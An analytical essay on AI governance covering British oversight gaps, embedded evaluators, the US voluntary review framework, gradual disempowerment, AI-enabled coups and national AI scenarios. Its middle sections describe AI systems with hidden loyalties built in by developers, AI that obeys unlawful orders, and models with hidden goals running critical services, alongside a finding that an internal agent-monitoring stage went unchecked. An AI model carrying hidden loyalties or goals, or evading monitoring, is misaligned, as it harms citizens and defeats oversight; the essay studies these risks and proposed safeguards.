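The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on November 18, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Five concern getting information: the government has no legal power to demand a model and no right to safety evidence before release, companies' safety claims are not independently checked, incident reporting is not compulsory, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The other five concern what happens once the government has the information. For example, the institute is not a regulator,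 and the government has no specific power to stop the release of a model the institute finds dangerous. New laws would fill some of these gaps, but most frontier developers are outside British jurisdiction and could leave the British market instead of complying, causing the loss of access that Reynolds fears.

Public expertise is useful even without legal powers. On November 29, the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The next day he read part of the letter to MPs and promised to publish it (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Without the institute, he would have had to rely on accounts from the companies or their critics.

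There are few independent experts, though. The chair of ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, also has a role at Anthropic. The chair of the Commons science committee raised this as a conflict of interest in a September letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). A government that rejected every adviser with ties to an AI company might have few left who knew how the latest models worked.

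### Outside inspectors inside the companies

Some companies now let outsiders work on their premises. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

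Such access can reveal things that outside tests would miss. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents and found that the company wasn't monitoring one important stage of training. OpenAI now monitors that stage for its most capable models.

METR's embedded evaluators have less authority than bank examiners. A bank examiner works for the government, has a legal right to see confidential records and belongs to an agency that can order the bank to change. METR's staff work inside Anthropic by invitation, and they can publish their findings but can't order changes. What they publish may also lack much of the most informative evidence, as METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research showed. Embedded evaluators improve public knowledge, but a government still needs its own staff to judge their findings and its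 own powers to act on them.

### America's voluntary framework

The US government has much better access to AI models than Britain's does. An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which companies can give the government their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Later that month, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another.

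On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. Standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. In October, a government task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

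An analysis in Lawfare describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice. Companies know what happened to Anthropic in June, and a company that can't safely decline a voluntary review effectively needs permission. The opposing argument is that no law requires approval, the June restrictions were brief, and companies have released many models since. If a company openly refused a review and released its model anyway, the outcome would settle much of the argument, but every company has good commercial reasons not to be first.

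The secrecy is a problem on either view. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information. Without published criteria, a company can't tell whether officials are treating it like its rivals, a court has little to judge a decision against, and Congress can't easily find out whether officials are protecting the public or rewarding their friends. The government has good reason to keep some of its tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. It could still publish the grounds for delaying a release, the time limits and how to appeal.

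The American case shows that a government can have expertise without being equally accountable for how it uses it. The US government probably knows more about unreleased models than any other government, but the public has less information about how it uses that knowledge than it would have under an ordinary licensing law.

### When a government needs its people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that accountability could weaken even if nobody tries to weaken it. Applied to governments, their argument has five steps:

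1. Governments serve their people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI could come to do much of that work, and taxes on its profits could replace taxes on wages.
3. Governments will have strong reasons to use it, because it is cheaper and because rival states will use it.
4. A government that no longer needs its people loses less by ignoring them.
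5. Votes and laws then protect people less well too, because whoever profits from AI can spend that money on changing them.

The evidence for the first step is historical. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had to offer schooling and, often, political rights. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pressure in South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens and can keep the support of the elite and the army by sharing out the money.

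Officials also limit governments because they can refuse to carry out orders. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officials, each with a 20 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The order gets through with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the officials, the probability rises to $0.8^2$, or 64 percent. The first figure is rough because real officials influence one another, but the example shows how automation could weaken an informal safeguard against unlawful orders.

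This could happen without public services getting worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, in which politicians still hold elections but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might be satisfied for years and discover how little influence they have only when they want something the government doesn't.

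There is little sign yet of the second step across a whole economy. According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century. If AI does begin to replace workers broadly, that share should fall well before governments stop depending on wage earners for revenue.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider deliberate seizures of power. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many failed because too few did. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of state could staff the army and ministries with AI systems that obey the leader even when the orders are illegal. A developer could build hidden loyalties into a model that the government later uses for defence. Or a small group could keep for itself a model far better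 than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that courts, universities and the press depend on people who develop expertise, debate one another and take responsibility for the result. They think ordinary use of AI erodes that expertise, cuts debate short and isolates people from each other, even when the AI works as intended. A judge who always starts from an AI draft, for example, may stop noticing what the draft leaves out. The argument is mostly conceptual, however, and institutions have survived earlier tools that took over skilled work. Their case would be stronger with evidence that courts using AI explain their decisions less well or correct fewer errors.

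### Votes, oil and better government

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that governments look after only the people they need. Most no longer work or serve in the army, and many pay little income tax, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers support pensions because they expect to retire themselves, and that governments need those workers. But a vote counts the same whether or not the voter pays tax, so people who have lost their jobs to AI can vote for a share of its profits as long as elections are fair and officials obey the winners.

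Rich natural resources don't rule out democracy. Norway has stayed a democracy since finding its large oil fields at the end of the 1960s, and Botswana has held regular elections despite relying on diamonds. Researchers disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that the countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew.

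Norway already had strong courts, political parties and tax offices when the oil money arrived, which is encouraging for established democracies that become rich from AI. But the comparison may be too comforting, because an oil state still needs people to be its soldiers, police and clerks. AI could replace some of these workers as well as making the state less dependent on taxpayers.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, raises a different objection, which is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Building AI takes power stations, chip factories, stable finance and a government that can enforce contracts. If mass unemployment or failing institutions disrupted these, progress might slow down before people lost their influence. That would stop the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but in an undesirable way.

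AI can also strengthen the institutions that hold governments to account. A small regulator could read every document a large company sends it, and an opposition party could check a budget overnight. In two British pilots, officials used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems. People who file lawsuits without lawyers are also holding institutions to account, including in civil rights cases, though judges would prefer shorter filings. Whether these gains outweigh the dangers depends a good deal on who gets the tools. If a ministry has a frontier model and the court it faces does not, the ministry gains power relative to the court, even if both have become more efficient.

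### Why the leading country may be more exposed

Countries without frontier AI companies have a bigger problem with expertise than the leading country does, as the Mythos episode showed, but the leading country's success may well put its accountability at greater risk.

AI profits mostly arise where the companies are based, so the leading country's government would be among the first that could fund itself from them. A government elsewhere whose workers lose wages to foreign AI has less revenue, but it still needs its remaining workers. The models most useful for seizing power would also exist first in the leading country, sometimes for months before anyone outside the company and a few government offices knew about them. The country's leaders may also find it hard to restrain companies they regard as essential to national security.

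The unpublished American framework already gives a few officials and company executives a say over which models the public can use. That may be a sensible way to handle an urgent danger, and nothing suggests that anyone is using it to take power. But in a dispute between the president and Congress, only the president's side would have early access to the strongest models and know the terms on which companies provided it.

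The leading country also has powers that others lack. Its courts have jurisdiction over the companies, its legislature can summon their executives, and its inspectors can visit their data centres. A country that runs its police or tax office on a foreign model may have no way to check the model for hidden loyalties. The leader's exposure therefore depends mostly on whether its institutions use the powers they already have.

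Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments and companies give several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems, test models for hidden loyalties and train them to refuse to help with a coup. Congress and the courts could have their own technical staff and the same models as the White House. These measures would cost very little compared with a data centre and would not require the United States to give up its lead, but the president and the companies would have to share an advantage they now hold alone.

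## What scenarios can and cannot show

How much a cutoff of AI access, lost wages or weakened courts could harm a country depends on how fast AI improves and how many countries can build it. Nobody knows either of these things, so governments and think tanks write scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future might go, which planners use to test whether their plans would still work. It does not include an estimate of how likely that future is.

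A forecast gives the probability of an event, so anyone can score it afterwards. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that Chinese models will trail American ones by more than a year at the end of 2028. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the gap is a year or less and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is longer.

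A model, like the one behind the RAND simulations, calculates what follows from stated assumptions. Planners might use a scenario with an 18-month gap to work out what a health ministry should do about it. Advocates describe a future to win support for a policy, for example by telling legislators that the gap will reach 18 months only if they pass a certain law.

### Five British futures

The UK Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It picked five important and very uncertain factors: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each factor it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. Checking whether each pair of outcomes made sense together reduced these to 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The most likely of the 13 could therefore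 have been left out because it was too similar to another.

The June 2026 update adds job losses as a sixth factor, so that a scenario can have wide use of AI without mass layoffs. It also scores each factor from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 (5⁶) combinations. The office describes five of them. In the table, a high score for "spread" means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

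| Future | Capability | Spread | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation | Effect on Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI is affordable but adds little to growth, and a market fall in 2028 briefly cuts investment |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Less dependence on the United States, but frequent and damaging cyberattacks |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s, but many workers struggle when AI fails |
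| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Unemployment reaches recession levels, profits go abroad and tax revenue falls |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | The best models arrive months after American officials get them, and AI systems with hidden goals run critical services |

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful scenarios to compare, because AI is equally capable in both. In the first, people stay involved in most work, and the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. In the second, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, open-weight models trail by about 18 months, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs. Equally capable AI could therefore leave Britain much richer or in a fiscal crisis. But the other five scores all differ between the two scenarios, so the comparison can't show which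 of them explains the different outcomes.

The office suggests testing a policy against all five scenarios, then adding shocks: a policy that fails, a trend that stops, or an unexpected event. The US order against Anthropic's models, which came in the same month as the update, would have been a good shock to test.

### The Carnegie grid

Winter-Levy and colleagues use only two factors, the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium. These give four worlds, which they call "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World".

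Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. The United States has the motive and the means to keep the best models to itself, and its allies lobby for access for at least their government agencies. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best option for some countries is a position in the AI supply chain, or some other tie, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

The names of the other three scenarios each suggest a strategy. If progress is slow and cheap models are nearly as good as the best, a country can gain by using AI better than its rivals do. If progress is fast and cheap models are good, everyone has powerful AI, and the danger for a country is that it changes too slowly. If progress is slow but the best models are much better than cheap ones, a country needs to be among those allowed to use the best.

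The two factors are linked. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that progress driven by huge amounts of compute would also favour the leading country. Faster progress also widens the capability gap that a given delay produces. If cheap models trail the frontier by 5.5 months and the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they are 6.4 points behind. If the frontier gained 28 points a year, the same delay would put them 12.8 points behind. A country could therefore move from Transform or Die to Chokepoint World even if the delay stayed at 5.5 months.

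The grid also leaves out what AI is most useful for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power can keep its models to itself if their main value is military, but if their value is economic, it benefits from a lead only by letting businesses, and ideally allies, use them. One country can also fit two scenarios at once. In 2026 the premium was small for summarising letters and large for finding software flaws, so a country's tax office and its cyber defence agency would need different strategies.

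### One country in four worlds

A hypothetical country produces $1 trillion a year. It has strong industry and institutions but cannot develop frontier AI, which makes it a middle power as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* defines the term.

Adopt for Advantage (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adapting frontier AI to government and the economy is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. In this scenario, most of a middle power's gains come from ordinary firms. If the country did as well as Britain does in the IMF staff model, AI would raise its annual output by about 8 percent, or $80 billion, after ten years. Losing a foreign supplier would do limited harm, because a downloaded model would be nearly as good.

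In Transform or Die, a country that delays loses much more output, because the same lag leaves it further behind when the leading economies grow faster. If they grow 10 percent a year, a country that follows the same path two years late produces about 17 percent less than they do. Criminals can download the same models as everyone else, so hospitals and banks have to fix their software quickly while they reorganise their work.

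In Tiered Access, the country has to bargain for access. Forethought suggests hosting secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, and using a lot of frontier AI so that cutting the country off would cost the companies more. But heavy use would also make a cutoff more harmful to the country, and a $1 trillion economy would account for only a small part of any leading company's sales. The country could instead align itself with a superpower, which Chatham House considers the most rational choice for some states, especially those facing acute security threats. The junior partner may have to accept the superpower's standards, and has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

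Slow progress also gives a jointly built model its best chance. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's introduction to an interview with him. If the partners together produced $25 trillion a year and shared the cost in proportion, this country would pay $5 billion a year. If they needed all four years to match today's best models, the leaders would by then be 56 points ahead at the present pace, but only 16 points ahead if progress slowed to 4 points a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more modestly that middle powers can't match American or Chinese AI individually but can preserve some choice by cooperating.

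In Chokepoint World, the country loses the best models, and leverage over the supply chain is worth more than in any other scenario. Henry Farrell, who helped develop the idea of weaponized interdependence, objects in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure. Suppose that ten countries can each halt chip production and that each has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year. Production then stops in about 18 percent of years (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and the country suffers along with everyone else.

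| Measure | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI but keep staff who can work without it | Main source of gains | Needed to keep up | Useful with second-best models | Keeps services running after a cutoff |
| Tested fallback on domestic machines | Nearly as good as the best | Nearly as good as the best | Covers everyday work | Covers essential services only |
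| Leverage over the supply chain | Little needed | Little needed | Helps in bargaining | Most valuable |
| Share in a joint frontier model | Mostly wasted | Mostly wasted | Most useful | Probably out of date on arrival |
| Shares in frontier companies | Poor returns | Uncertain returns | Good returns | High returns, if the companies' government allows them |

Only the first two measures clearly help in all four worlds. Under the earlier loss formula for cutoffs, losing access for a year would cost this country $20 billion without a fallback and $5 billion with one. A fallback that cost $500 million a year would be worth having if the yearly chance of such a cutoff were above one in 30, and it would cost a tenth as much as a share in the joint model. A small team that tests models would also help in all four worlds, because it could tell the government which one it was in.

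Winter-Levy and colleagues warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, when nobody could have known how valuable they would become, and would be worse off today if it hadn't. This is a good argument for making some large bets, but it leaves out countries whose bets failed. In 1982, Japan began a large state project to build AI computers, which had little commercial success.

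### What the writers want

Jackson describes four futures between radical abundance and catastrophe. All four assume AI brings large benefits, and they differ only in how much damage accidents, misuse and disruption cause. In the milder futures, resilience mainly protects profits and market positions. In the harsher ones, incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains and labour markets, and resilience can determine whether an organisation or even a state survives.

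This design favours Jackson's argument. If the benefits are the same in every future, a country can get ahead only by losing less than others. A set of scenarios that also varied the benefits might include one in which a careless country learned so much faster that it stayed ahead. Jackson also leaves out who gains and who loses within each country, so a future with high net benefits could still be bad for most workers. RAND has advised governments on disaster preparedness for decades, so it isn't surprising that Jackson, a RAND researcher, recommends more of it, though that doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

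*Europe 2031* argues from a regional interest that Europe should control a chokepoint. Some of its writers are investors, who could profit if governments spent more on European technology companies.

The clearest case of advocacy is Anthropic's *2028*, published on May 14, 2026. In its first scenario, American policymakers tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. In the second, they don't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also adopts AI faster, sells cheap data centres and models abroad, and gains influence over the countries that buy them.

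Each scenario pairs one policy with one result, which leaves out two possibilities. The United States could tighten its controls and China could keep up anyway through better algorithms, or the United States could do nothing and stay ahead because China can't make enough chips. Including either would weaken the case for the policies Anthropic wants, which are tighter controls, action against distillation and promotion of American AI abroad. Each of these policies would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors or enlarge its market.

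Anthropic may still be right about compute, where the evidence for an American advantage is strong. Its first scenario also includes a claim that people can check in 2028. If the controls have stayed tight and the lead is still six to nine months, the policy will have achieved much less than the company expected.

The paper lists resilience as one of four fronts in the competition but says it will not focus on it. Both of its scenarios treat the spread of American AI as good for democracies, and neither considers what would happen if the US government cut off its allies' access. Four weeks after the paper appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using its two best models.

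### Stories without odds

The lack of probabilities makes scenarios hard to use for expensive decisions. Suppose the joint model, at $5 billion a year, would be worth $12 billion a year to the imagined country if the frontier premium turned out to be large and $1 billion if it turned out to be small. With a probability $p$ of a large premium, joining pays if

$$12p + 1(1-p) > 5$$

which means that $p$ has to be above about 36 percent. A government that thinks a large premium has a 20 percent chance should stay out, and one that thinks it has a 50 percent chance should join. The four worlds can't tell it which is right.

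The Government Office for Science replies that some uncertainty is too deep for probabilities. That is a fair reason not to publish precise figures, but a minister who approves or rejects the $5 billion is still acting as if $p$ were above or below 36 percent. Writing that guess down is usually better, because others can then challenge it.

Experts don't agree on a figure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* surveyed more than 350 people, mostly in foreign policy, about the world in 2035. Some 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Only 10 percent gave a score near the middle of the scale. These are shares of experts, not probabilities, so a planner shouldn't put 46 percent into the formula, but with so few answers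 near the middle, it seems wise to prepare for both extremes. The experts agreed more about rules, with over 80 percent doubting that countries would govern AI coherently. That counts against Augmented Growth, the only British scenario with strong cooperation.

AI might help estimate the missing probabilities. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, with much less money and effort. But planners mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how much a stricter export rule would raise the chance of a large premium. Researchers do not yet know how well AI can make these forecasts.

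The office leaves out British policy so that officials can test their own ideas against each future. Another objection is that this makes some futures look worse than they would be. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and the government does nothing, which is unlikely for an elected government. The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, Britain agrees on shared safety standards with the other Five Eyes countries, which is itself a policy decision.

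A well-told story can also seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher figure, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. Detail has the same effect in AI scenarios. Even if each of the six features of a British future had an independent 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance of all six coming true would be only about 26 percent (0.8⁶).

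Jackson similarly complains that a lot of thinking about AI concentrates on human extinction or limitless wealth. A future with a damaging but survivable accident every few months is harder to turn into a story, though it may be the one emergency planners most need to prepare for.

### How far to trust the slow futures

Two of the five British futures assume that AI progress slows after 2028. Treating all five as equally likely would give a slowdown a 40 percent chance, which recent experience suggests is too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026,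 but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July.

AI experts made better forecasts but still underestimated the pace of progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd also underestimated progress, expecting AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September it had scored 94 percent.

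Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. At least on this test, typical respondents expected more progress by the end of 2025 than Todd did by the end of 2026. But the survey's larger misses were also underestimates, by about 13 points on simple computer tasks and 20 points on a test of hacking skills.

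The slow futures already look dated in mathematics. At the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself. AI passed that point in mathematics in 2026. The office's middle path, in which AI far outperforms expert mathematicians by 2030, is closer to what has happened.

A slowdown is still possible. In Open Frontier, the cause is a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips, and the fact that people underestimated AI benchmark results for 18 months is not evidence about the chance of a war in East Asia. Todd's comparison is good evidence against progress fading without a specific cause, but much weaker evidence against an outside shock.

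Todd's examples also measure what AI can do and what its makers earn, not how much it changes the rest of the economy. The office admits that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, but none of its five scenarios combines the two. Late 2026 looked rather like that combination. AI was settling famous mathematical problems but failing to produce office work that Epoch AI would accept, and Furman could find only small productivity gains. In such a future, the threats to a country without frontier developers could grow much sooner than the benefits, because an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to reorganise around it.
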